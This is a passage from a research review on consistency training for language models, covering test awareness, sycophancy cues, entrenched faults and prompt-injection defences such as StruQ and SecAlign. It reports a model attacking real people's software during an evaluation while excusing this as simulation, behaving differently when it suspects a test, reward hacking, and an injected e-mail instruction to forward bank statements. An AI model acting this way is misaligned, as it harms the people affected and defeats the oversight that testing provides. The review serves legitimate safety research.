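Matching the lowest rate would aim for good behaviour everywhere, but the test would then show about 2% whether or not the training had changed what the model does in real use. In a post about the paper, Imran and colleagues instead suggest using deployment-like prompts as the reference. If that works, the model takes more shortcuts in the test, and the developer can see a problem that the test did not show before.

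Applying RMCT to test awareness would mean deliberately training a model to misbehave in tests as often as it does in use. The developer could then measure the misbehaviour and reduce it with ordinary safety training. Imran and colleagues say they are unsure about the safety training step, and they have not yet tried RMCT on test awareness.

Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test, so the reference also cannot depend on that assumption. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. Here, believing it was in a test accompanied worse behaviour. RMCT could in principle handle cases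 where behaviour improves and cases where it worsens, since its reward changes sign with the gap.

The incident also shows why it is useful for a model to say that it suspects a test, since the investigators could read the model's justification and see that it was wrong. But Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a model's stated belief that it is in a test may be an excuse rather than the real reason for its actions, and preserving such statements does not guarantee that they are accurate.

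### Objections to training for consistency in tests

Elstner, a co-author of the RMCT paper, had earlier objected to using BCT for this purpose because the model would have to read a hint that it was in a test and then write as if it had never seen it. Elstner summarised the lesson the model might learn as "know it internally, don't let it into your reasoning."

A user's guess is often irrelevant to the right answer, whereas a sign that the model is being tested is true information about its situation. Elstner was not sure this distinction was clean, but worried that a model might learn to suppress a whole category of information about its circumstances. In the same comment, Elstner proposed a reinforcement learning version that would score only the final action, which is essentially what RMCT does.

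Scoring only the action removes the direct pressure to stay silent about the test, but it does not make the model believe that it is in ordinary use. The model may still recognise the test and learn which behaviour the training rewards. If it recognises a different kind of test later, its awareness could affect its behaviour again. If mentions of a test are correlated with the behaviour that the training discourages, RMCT could also make the model less likely to mention a test it has noticed.

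Elstner also pointed out that training on outputs could stop working while appearing to succeed. Suppose the model in the example starts treating every training prompt as a test, including the deployment-like ones, and takes shortcuts 2% of the time on all of them. The gap is then zero, so every reward is zero and training stops changing the model, yet it may still take shortcuts 20% of the time with real users.

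This is a practical concern with current models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In 96% of cases in its testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model may suspect a test even when the prompt looks like ordinary use to the developer.

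A model might also become consistent only where developers train or check for consistency. Whatever made it behave differently in tests, such as earlier training that rewarded it for looking good, would remain. Imran and colleagues argue that if this pressure is strong enough, the model may satisfy both it and the consistency training by being consistent on the training and test prompts and inconsistent elsewhere. The developer would then trust the tests more than before, despite having less reason to trust them.

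For these reasons, they propose training a separate copy with the method and using it only for diagnosis. They do not recommend adding the method to the standard training of models that people will use. If the copy behaves very differently from the original on a test, the original may have been responding to signs of the test, and the developer can investigate further.

Such a difference would not prove that the original was gaming the test, because consistency training may have changed other behaviour too. Finding no difference would be even weaker evidence, because the original might already behave the same in tests and in use, or the copy might never have learned to do so.

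## What models learn: right and wrong cues, position and mechanism

Tests of consistency training usually use cues that point to a wrong answer. A model that ignores every suggestion then scores as well as one that recognises bad suggestions, so these tests cannot distinguish the two. Gupta and colleagues designed an experiment that can distinguish them. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt opened with a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", and the models replied with a single letter. The researchers recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched.

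### Correct suggestions lose influence too

Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong suggestion makes a model choose the suggested option on questions it answers correctly without a cue. Helpful-cue following is how often a correct suggestion makes the model answer correctly on questions it gets wrong without a cue. Selective training would lower harmful-cue following and mostly preserve helpful-cue following. Gupta and colleagues call a result selective if harmful-cue following falls by at least 5 percentage points and helpful-cue following falls by no more than half as much.

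All four methods made wrong suggestions less effective. Before training, these suggestions misled Gemma on 49% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and Llama on 56%. After training, they misled Gemma on 9% to 26% and Llama on 4% to 35%, depending on the method. Five other kinds of cue lost less influence, and one gained some. After BCT, an argument for a wrong option misled Gemma on 82% of questions, up from 74%, and Llama on 74%, up from 51%.

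The comparison of right and wrong suggestions used another 400 questions, with six wordings of the suggestion in four positions. The table shows the drop in cue following, in percentage points, for each kind of cue.

| Model and method | Fall in helpful following | Fall in harmful following | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 38 | 30 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 31 | 25 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 28 | 21 | 1.32 |
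| Gemma, RMCT | 42 | 38 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 15 | 4 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 25 | 19 | 1.33 |
| Llama, AttCT | 23 | 17 | 1.36 |
| Llama, RMCT | 47 | 38 | 1.24 |

A selective method would have a ratio of 0.5 or less. The ratio for BCT on Llama is so high mainly because BCT barely reduced harmful following there. The other ratios make the training look slightly worse than it was, because the untrained models followed correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, so helpful following had further to fall. Helpful and harmful following fell by about the same proportion of their starting levels.

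The two measures also use different questions, which could distort the comparison. To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, and suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before BCT, Gemma followed the correct suggestion on 62% of these questions and the wrong one on 57%. After BCT, the figures were 6% and 5%. Across all the methods and both models, the drop in following correct suggestions was within 7 points of the drop in following wrong ones.

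This test also shows that the untrained models barely distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones on questions they could not answer correctly on their own, so training had little of this ability to remove. It did remove a cruder but still useful tendency to defer to the suggestion when the model's own answer was wrong anyway.

### Why the training has this effect

Ignoring the cue minimises the loss even when the cue is right. Of the 1,213 training suggestions, 239 named the correct option. For 144 of these, Gemma gave a different answer without the cue, so the training example taught it to reject a correct suggestion. For Llama, the number was 114.

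The training data also gave the models no reason to follow the user's suggestions, which were right about 20% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice among four options. A model that had learned exactly how reliable they were would have ignored them almost completely.

Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of target that depend on whether the cue is right. The first, Bayes-BCT, treats the suggestion as evidence from a user who is right with probability r. The target probability of each answer a, out of K options, is proportional to

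p_frozen(a | cue-free prompt) · L(a)

where L(a) is r for the suggested option and (1 − r)/(K − 1) for each of the others. In the earlier worked example, the frozen model gave the correct option A a probability of 0.70 and the suggested option B a probability of 0.15. With r = 0.5, the target becomes 0.54 for A and 0.35 for B. With r = 0.8, it becomes 0.26 for A and 0.68 for B, so the training example now teaches the model to follow a wrong suggestion.

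On Gemma, Bayes-BCT with r = 0.8 preserved more of the helpful following than ordinary BCT, but it also removed less of the harmful following, and the ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.45. This r was far from the true reliability of the training suggestions, which would have produced almost the same targets as BCT.

The second variant used the correct answers. It kept the model's cue-free answer if that was right, replaced a wrong answer with the correct one if the cue named it, and discarded all other examples. On Gemma, the ratio fell only to 1.06. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful following. One likely reason is that nothing in the prompt showed the model which suggestions were right, although the developer knew.

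### The position of the cue

The next table shows the percentage of harmful-cue following that each method removed when the suggestion appeared in different positions. Training used only the first position. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong suggestions more often than the untrained model.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
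|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Late suggestions misled the models more often even before training. At the end of the prompt, they misled the untrained Gemma on 88% of the questions it knew, compared with 49% at the start. But this does not explain why training worked less well on late suggestions. Among wordings and positions that had similar effects on the untrained Llama, ACT removed 82% of harmful following when the suggestion came before the options and only 17% when it came after them. New wordings mattered much less. When the suggestion came before the options, the methods generally worked about as well on phrasings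 that never occurred in training.

RMCT on Llama is the exception, since it removed most harmful following in every position. Much of Gemma's apparent resistance after RMCT comes from its habit of answering D, because a model that answers D regardless of the prompt appears to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. Gupta and colleagues therefore recounted, treating any wrong answer as a failure and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter. The reduction for Gemma RMCT shrank from 54% to 18% with the cue just after the options, and from 38% to 10% with the cue at the end. For Llama RMCT, it was still 63% and 51%.

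RMCT's reward does not discourage this habit, and Gemma collapsed to a single answer at most of the learning rates Gupta and colleagues tried. With the optional reward that keeps the cue-free answer rates steady, Gemma had no strong preference for one letter. By the stricter count, this version removed 38% of harmful following when the cue came just after the options and 30% when it came at the end.

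A more direct remedy is to vary the cue's position during training, as Chua and colleagues did. When Gupta and colleagues put each training cue in one of the four positions at random, BCT removed 93% of Gemma's harmful following of cues at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. On Llama, it removed 55% at that position, where ordinary BCT had made the problem worse, but its effect at the start of the prompt fell from 72% to 38%. Neither model became selective. Gemma's accuracy on cue-free questions fell to 37%, compared with 45% before training and 41% after ordinary BCT.

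Training may not need to vary the cue's position. A version of BCT that computed the loss only on the answer, left out the general instruction data and used a ten times higher learning rate removed 85% of Gemma's harmful following of cues at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue came first. Ordinary BCT also computed the loss on the prompt, so most of the tokens it trained on belonged to the question.

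### Whether training removes the influence

Each layer divides attention among several heads that work in parallel. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues found that a few heads in the middle and late layers carry much of a cue's effect on multiple-choice answers. "Reader" heads attend to the letter that the cue names, and "writer" heads pass much of the cue's effect on to the answer. The heads exist before a model becomes an assistant. Fine-tuning a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues was enough to make it follow cues in chat format.

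Gupta and colleagues used these heads to test whether consistency training removes the mechanism. They reran each trained model on the questions where a cue still misled it. At the position where the answer begins, they replaced the output of the known heads (seven in Gemma, three in Llama) with its value on the cue-free prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model, compared with 82% in untrained Gemma and 65% in untrained Llama. Replacing the output of randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%.

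The remaining errors therefore still depend on the same heads, so training has not disabled those heads. The test used only errors that survived training, so it is weaker evidence about the answers that training corrected. Most of the surviving errors involved kinds of cue that the models had not trained on. After BCT on Gemma, for instance, only 30 of 823 errors involved the trained cue. The heads also contribute only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers, so the finding may not extend beyond multiple choice.

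A second experiment looked for the location of the change. The researchers copied the attention weights from one block of a trained model's layers into the untrained model. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the known heads reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrections. Copying the block after them reproduced at most 8%. On questions that these methods had corrected, Gemma's reader heads paid about a fifth less attention to the cue, while on questions where the cue still worked, their attention hardly changed. This suggests that ACT and AttCT work partly by reducing what reaches the heads. (The experiment could not test RMCT, which also changes other kinds of weights.)

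If the mechanism is still there, later training might bring the behaviour back. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each trained model on 2,000 ordinary instructions. In the ACT-trained Llama model, for example, harmful following of the trained cue rose from 24% to 43%, but it also rose from 56% to 70% in a Llama model without consistency training. Once they subtracted this general rise, no method showed a clear relapse.

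Fine-tuning that deliberately restores the behaviour works much faster. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Most prompts told the model to please a user who held a false belief, and the targets were the model's own answers and reasoning without that pressure, as in BCT. After training, QwQ affirmed a false claim on 1% of test questions and R1 on 5%. Ten more training steps on examples of giving in to the pressure raised these figures to 65% and 83%, close to or above their original levels. A hundred steps on honest answers to ordinary questions had little effect.

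### Other tests of accepting good input

The main experiment used small models that answered with single letters, although BCT and RMCT were designed for step-by-step reasoning. The methods also differed in which weights they trained and how many updates they made, and Gupta and colleagues chose the learning rates with a score that gives no credit for following a correct cue. The ranking of the methods is therefore uncertain. The lack of selectivity is better supported, because it also appeared at neighbouring learning rates and, for ACT and AttCT on Llama, with the training data of Gautam and colleagues.

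Tang and Khanna found a similar loss in their larger models when a user suggested the correct answer. QwQ's rate of agreement fell from 92% to 76%, and R1's from 89% to 50%. The models also became less responsive to the system prompt in general, which Tang and Khanna call "context blindness". Before training, the models kept 27 and 28 of the 30 secrets they were asked to keep; after training, each kept 2. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not reveal this, because their prompts contain no such instructions.

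They largely fixed the problem by starting each target's reasoning with a short passage in which the model acknowledged the pressure and declined to let it affect the answer, and by mixing in ordinary system-prompt tasks with the original model's responses. The models again kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets, followed instructions about as well as before, and almost never affirmed false claims.

However, agreement with correct users did not recover, and was 77% for QwQ and 53% for R1. Most of the loss came from questions that the models could not answer alone, where QwQ's agreement fell from 82% to 30% and R1's from 81% to 25%. Before training, the models also accepted false suggestions on about half of these questions, and afterwards they almost never did. Tang and Khanna consider this change of policy acceptable, since a model without its own answer cannot distinguish correct suggestions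 from false ones.

Training a model to resist unsupported opinions can also make it ignore evidence, which is harder to defend. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach four open-weight models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. They then gave the models reference notes that supported the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong. The training worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the models also became less likely to update on evidence. In one of the worst cases, on a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to objections 33 points less often but corrected itself from a reference note 54 points less often.

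Larger models show a similar link without extra training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, system prompts that warned four Claude and GPT models against sycophancy made them less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept answers from reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

### Teaching a model when to accept a suggestion

Training can improve both behaviours if it includes examples of each. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn the models wrote several alternative replies, and the researchers scored each by how many correct answers it led to, including later in the debate. They used DPO to train models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version used only examples of resisting a wrong answer, another only of accepting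 a right one, and a third equal numbers of both. The table shows how often each model ended up with the correct answer, in percent.

| Model and training | Other speaker argues for a wrong answer | Other speaker argues for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5 | 61.5 |
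| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist was especially damaging to the 70B model. In some runs, it began refusing to answer questions at all.

The balanced model seems to decide by comparing how plausible it finds the two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. This strategy suits open-ended trivia, where a model may recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. In multiple choice, the model has already seen every option, so a bare suggestion gives it nothing new to recognise. That may be one reason Gupta and colleagues found so little selectivity even before training.

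Training on examples of both kinds does not guarantee success. When Ma and colleagues trained on both resisting objections and accepting evidence, the two behaviours failed to improve together in 7 of 16 cases. Making cues right half the time also does not necessarily teach a model to judge them. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on wrong cues kept its answer less often when a correct cue appeared (71% of the time, down from 90%), which they attribute to a learned habit of rejecting whatever the cue names. Training on an even mix of right and wrong cues avoided this. But their reward made ignoring the cue the best policy, so the mix mainly kept the model from learning that habit.

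A model can judge a suggestion better if the prompt includes information about the source. In Yang and Yeung's *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a source contradicts the model and states its own accuracy. The model should change its answer only if that accuracy is higher than its confidence in the answer. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should overturn an answer held with 70% confidence, but not one held with 80%.

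Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on preferences that rewarded resisting pressure and accepting testimony, regardless of the source's reliability. As the weight on acceptance increased, the model went from never following a reliable source to following one 97% of the time, but its rejection of a source that was right only half the time fell from 85% to zero. It was then trained with DPO on examples where the right decision depended on the stated reliability, and its rate of right decisions rose from 64% before training to 84%.

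Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct responses achieved only 50%. BCT also uses supervised fine-tuning, so better targets alone may not make it selective. But the DPO-trained model relies on the accuracy that a source claims for itself, even when a separate record contradicts the claim, so an attacker could mislead it by claiming a high accuracy.

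## When the cue-free answer is itself bad

Training on cue-free answers copies whatever the model does when the cue is absent, including its errors, biases and bad habits. Irpan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and warn that the training can make a model consistently unsafe. (Unlearning has a similar problem, because a model retrained without certain data may still know the facts in it from other sources.)

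### How a fault spreads

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 60% of cued prompts and 10% of cue-free ones. Training that perfectly removes the cue's effect lowers the cued rate only to 10%. If the cue-free rate is 80%, the same training raises the cued rate from 60% to 80%. A developer can predict the direction of the change by measuring both rates before training.

The usual measures of a cue's influence would not distinguish the two examples. They measure the gap between the cued and cue-free responses, which is zero in both examples after perfect training.

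If the targets reproduce the model's full range of answers, training can't, in principle, make the fault more common than it already was on cue-free prompts. Using only the most likely answer removes this limit. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, that answer becomes the only target, and training pushes the error rate towards 100%. Selecting the answers that the model is most confident in carries a similar risk. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026), which is about training a model on selected answers of its own, warns that this can amplify confident errors but doesn't report it as a finding.

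### Models with a fault built in

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute studied this problem by fine-tuning models to misbehave and then giving them consistency training. Their main experiments tested four kinds of misbehavior in open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

The first fault was reward hacking, in which models exploited flaws in how a task was scored, for instance by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The second was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. The third was a spurious correlation that models learned between the word "ambiance" and positive restaurant reviews. The fourth was sycophancy. Models trained on about 20 greatest common divisor problems, in which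 the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, tended to confirm wrong answers as well.

The table shows the average rate of each fault before consistency training and the change in percentage points afterwards. The number in brackets is how many of the 20 runs ended with a lower rate.

| Fault | Rate before | Change after BCT | Change after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −48.5 (19) | −55.2 (20) |
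| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −17.5 (19) | −17.2 (19) |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | −13.2 (14) | +9.5 (6) |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +10.0 (7) | +18.8 (2) |

The reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment are statistically significant for both methods, and so is the rise in sycophancy after ACT. The rise in sycophancy after BCT is not significant (p = 0.26), nor is the change in the spurious correlation after either method. The test uses only the number of runs that improved, with a strict threshold to allow for 28 comparisons. But the runs are repeats on at most five models, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

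### Why sycophancy rose

In earlier experiments, by contrast, BCT and ACT made ordinary models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani explain that ordinary models usually answer well without the cue, whereas the models they trained were already sycophantic, so the cue-free targets were often sycophantic too.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the paper's example very well. The cue-free prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the cued prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks if that is right. The cue-free prompt contains no suggestion to agree with, so the answer to it can't be sycophantic in the usual sense. It could still be wrong, or show a habit of praise and confirmation that the model learned along with the fault. A count of how many cue-free targets were bad would help settle this.

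Damage to the models may also have affected the results. On MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, the models averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with about 52% for models trained with the other methods in the study. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the averages were 1.5% after BCT and 5.0% after ACT. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models often gave no usable answer.

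A model in that state would also struggle to carry out a reward hack, so some of the 50-point reduction may come from lost ability. In the sycophancy test, the judge model had to label every response as either agreeing with or correcting the user, even if the response was nonsense. BCT did little harm to general ability when Chua and colleagues used it, so more careful training may not produce effects of this size.

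Africa and Mani also tested five methods that don't remove a cue. These methods generate one or more answers to a prompt, then select, score or revise them and train the model on the result. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training as an assistant, and fell by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points on both.

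Ordinary assistant training may therefore protect a model from this effect, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. It also doesn't show that assistant training can fix the problem afterwards, because the instruction-tuned model had that training before the researchers made it sycophantic.

### Stable and brittle faults

The paper proposes that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same when the prompt changes and suppresses faults that vary with the prompt. For example, agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, whereas a reward hack has to suit the particular task.

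To support this, Africa and Mani compared the training answers that an 8B and a 70B Llama model produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the hacks varied and included repeating a question to raise a count and guessing the test cases.

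But this comparison measures how much two models differ, not whether one model's behaviour stays the same when the prompt changes. The results for larger models are also awkward for the theory. With the five methods that don't remove a cue, reward hacking usually fell in smaller models but rose in all ten runs on 70B models, by 23 points on average. The paper suggests that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour stable. That may be right, but unless researchers measure stability before training, the theory can explain a change in either direction.

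In a control experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own most likely answer to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Some of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore come from further training on the model's own text. The rise in sycophancy needs another explanation, which is not yet clear from the evidence. Neither fault became more common in the control, although training only on the most likely answer should have made a common fault more common.

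It is also unclear how well these models represent real ones. A fault that comes from 20 examples may be more or less stable than one that develops during ordinary training. The researchers did not test deliberate deception. They expect it to be a stable fault, so consistency training might strengthen it.

When the training targets are cue-free answers, a simpler way to predict whether training will help is to check whether the fault appears without the cue. Africa and Mani taught the models to give risky financial advice using prompts in which users said they were willing to take significant risks, and the same statement was the cue in BCT and ACT. Because the models had learned the fault with the cue present, their cue-free answers were probably better. If so, copying those answers would help whether the fault was stable or brittle.

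### Keeping only good targets

The most direct remedy is to discard bad cue-free answers before training. Irpan and colleagues did this by keeping a harmful request only if the model refused it. They acknowledge that people still have to design such filters, so the method needs some supervision. But judging whether an answer is acceptable is often easier than writing a good one.

A filter also changes the target. The model no longer learns its whole range of cue-free responses, but only

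p_frozen(y | cue-free prompt, y is acceptable)

If a model refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time, a developer can sample several responses and train only on the refusals. The model can then become safer than it was without the cue. A developer using ACT can drop the whole prompt but can't select refusals, because ACT matches activations on the prompt, before the model has produced a response.

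Filtering works best when few cue-free answers are bad. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 10% of the bad ones. If 5% of the cue-free answers are bad, about 0.5% of the targets left after filtering are bad. If 80% are bad, the filter discards 72% of the data, and 29% of what remains is still bad.

Filtering can also help when the targets are good. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues left out claims that a model could not label correctly, expecting that it might otherwise learn to answer at random whenever a user gave an opinion. Each model therefore had its own training set, without the claims that were hardest for it. The drawback is that users' opinions may influence the model most on those claims.

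### Removing the fault first

If most cue-free answers are bad, it makes more sense to improve them before training the model to copy them. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before applying consistency training.

Gautam and Shah followed this order in the experiment where BCT nearly eliminated misalignment that returned with a system prompt from training (*Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*). They first fine-tuned three models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, using what Anthropic calls inoculation prompting to tie the bad behaviour to that system prompt. Without the prompt, the models almost never gave misaligned answers. BCT then used about 200 of each model's answers without the prompt as targets.

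BCT worked about equally well whether or not the researchers filtered out misaligned targets. One would expect this, since the first stage had already made nearly all the cue-free answers good.

The protection was only partial. When the system prompt told the models to be malicious and evil, they still gave misaligned answers 11% to 17% of the time, compared with 60% for the original models. A reader asked in the comments on the post whether the training might teach a model to ignore system prompts regardless of their content. The reply conceded that a model might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and proposed testing whether anything else was lost. Tang and Khanna had found that their models stopped following many legitimate system prompts after similar training.

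Targets can also come from a copy of the model that never had the fault. In one of their experiments on reward hacking, Africa and Mani replaced half of the training answers with answers from the original 8B model. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this was the base or the instruction-tuned version.) The reduction in reward hacking doubled, from 19.5% to 39.0%. When the replacements came from a stronger 70B model instead, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures should have been the same, because both were measured with no answers replaced, so differences of about 5 points could be noise.

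### Taking the target from a better prompt

A model that behaves badly by default may behave well when asked to. In recontextualisation, which Irpan and colleagues credit to Azarbal and colleagues (2025), the developer generates answers with a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then trains the model to give those answers to a prompt that encourages bad behaviour. For example, the model might write an answer under the instruction "Correct the user if they are wrong", then be trained to give the same answer under the instruction "Agree with the user".

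Irpan and colleagues regard BCT as a form of recontextualisation in which the better prompt is the one without the cue. Adding an instruction makes the method more flexible, but the target then shows how the model responds to the developer's instruction rather than how it behaves without the cue. Any side effects of the instruction's wording, such as needless corrections, therefore become part of the target.

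In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested how the size of the mismatch between the two prompts affects the result. In their main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote answers of one length and was then trained on them with prompts that asked for other lengths. Larger mismatches changed the length of the model's answers more. When the training answers were a quarter as long as those the prompt would normally elicit, the model's answers became about half as long on average.

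Mismatched training did not produce the shortest answers. When the final prompt asked for brevity, the best mismatched training shortened answers by 19.0%, compared with 20.1% after training on the same answers with no length instruction.

The likely reason is that the models became worse at following instructions about length. The researchers measured how much answer length varied between prompts that asked for different lengths, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This fell from 0.81 before training to 0.29 after training on fairly short answers paired with requests for very detailed ones. After training without a length instruction, it was 0.89. Training on the mismatched pairs had shortened the model's answers partly by making it less responsive to what the user asked for.

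They also trained GPT-4.1 on honest solutions to 100 programming problems. Each problem came with an incorrect test, so a program could pass all the tests only by cheating. The training greatly reduced cheating under most prompts. Whether the training prompts encouraged cheating, discouraged it or didn't mention it made little difference. The solutions came from an existing dataset, so this experiment did not test whether a better prompt produces better targets.

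### Testing again after training

If the target answers are bad, a trained model can show the same fault with and without the cue, and comparing the two responses won't reveal it. A test after training therefore has to measure how often the fault occurs on both kinds of prompt. It also has to cover faults that the training was not meant to change. For example, when Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when users rejected its answers, BCT increased the influence of arguments for a wrong answer by 14.4 points.

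On a separate test, the model's rate of agreement with users' views rose from 91% to about 94% after all four consistency methods. It rose by the same amount in a control model trained on ordinary instructions, so the consistency targets probably didn't cause the increase.

In Africa and Mani's study, scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score means more harmful help, although one passage in the appendix describes the rise as an improvement in safety. The average after BCT was only 0.015, but this isn't reassuring, because the same models scored close to chance on MMLU, and a model that can barely answer questions can't give much help with harmful requests.

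## Prompt injection: answering as if the planted instruction were absent

A user asks an AI agent, a model that can operate tools such as a mailbox, to summarise the day's e-mails. One e-mail contains a line telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker plants the instruction in something the agent will read for the user, rather than writing to the agent directly.

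The cue is the planted instruction, and the cue-free target is the summary the model would have written from the same e-mails without it.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful, whereas in an indirect injection the user is honest and the planted instruction can look harmless. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses a model to check whether an e-mail is trying to sell something, when the e-mail itself contains an instruction to output "no". Because that instruction looks harmless, a model that refuses only harmful requests would not refuse it.

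A model that ignores the planted instruction loses little, since an attacker's instruction rarely helps with the user's task. But the model has to ignore one sentence of the e-mail and still use the rest, which is difficult.

### Separating the request from the data

Chen and colleagues trace the weakness to an old design fault, sending commands and data through the same channel. Early telephone networks had this fault, which let callers make free calls by playing the network's control tone. Databases had it too, until engineers began to pass commands and data separately.

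StruQ does the same for language models. It puts the trusted request and the untrusted data in separate fields marked with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes any copies of those tokens from the data.

The fields only help if the model treats them differently. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on a public set of requests and answers, leaving at least half of the examples unchanged. In the others, they added a second request to the end of the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the first. The label was always the answer to the trusted request, taken from the dataset rather than generated by the model, so this trains the model to answer as if the planted instruction were absent.

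In two models with 7 billion parameters, training cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from as much as 96% to at most 2%. Attacks that a program had optimised for each input were harder to stop. On Llama, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for attacks written by another language model, and from 97% to 58% for attacks that used Llama's own gradients.

SecAlign, a later method from the same group, replaces the single label with a pair of responses. One follows the trusted request, the other follows the planted instruction, and DPO trains the model to prefer the first. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, uses the undefended model to generate both responses. The model produces the preferred response by answering the request without the injection, so it never sees the cue when writing the target. It produces the rejected response by answering the planted instruction alone.

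Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested StruQ and SecAlign independently. They found that both defenses had substantially reduced the models' general ability and remained vulnerable to known attacks. The original tests missed these problems partly because they used very few planted instructions, often just a request to print a fixed phrase. They also measured ability by comparing the defended model with a similar undefended one, which is uninformative if both perform poorly.

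The planted instructions used in training can also be too easy to reject. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example in which the right answer is "True" and the planted instruction is a multiplication problem with the answer 98. A real attacker may want a far more plausible answer, such as a recommendation for product 3 instead of product 1. Gong and colleagues had a model write planted instructions whose answers were wrong but close to the right one, such as "False" instead of "True", and gave the closest ones more weight in training. On questions about scientific papers, this reduced the success rate of attacks without optimisation to 7%, compared with 45% for Meta-SecAlign.

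### Scoring each token

Peng and colleagues argue that earlier defences share a different weakness: they judge a response as a whole. Their method, SecOPD, adapts on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token. The teacher is often a stronger model, but in SecOPD it is a frozen copy of the student, and its only advantage is that its prompt contains no injection.

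1. Take a request with a document, and insert a planted instruction into the document.
2. Have the model being trained answer this prompt, including any reasoning it writes first.
3. Give the frozen model the original document and the same request. For each token in the answer, record the probability that the frozen model assigns to it, given the tokens before it.
4. Calculate a score for each token from the two models' probabilities.
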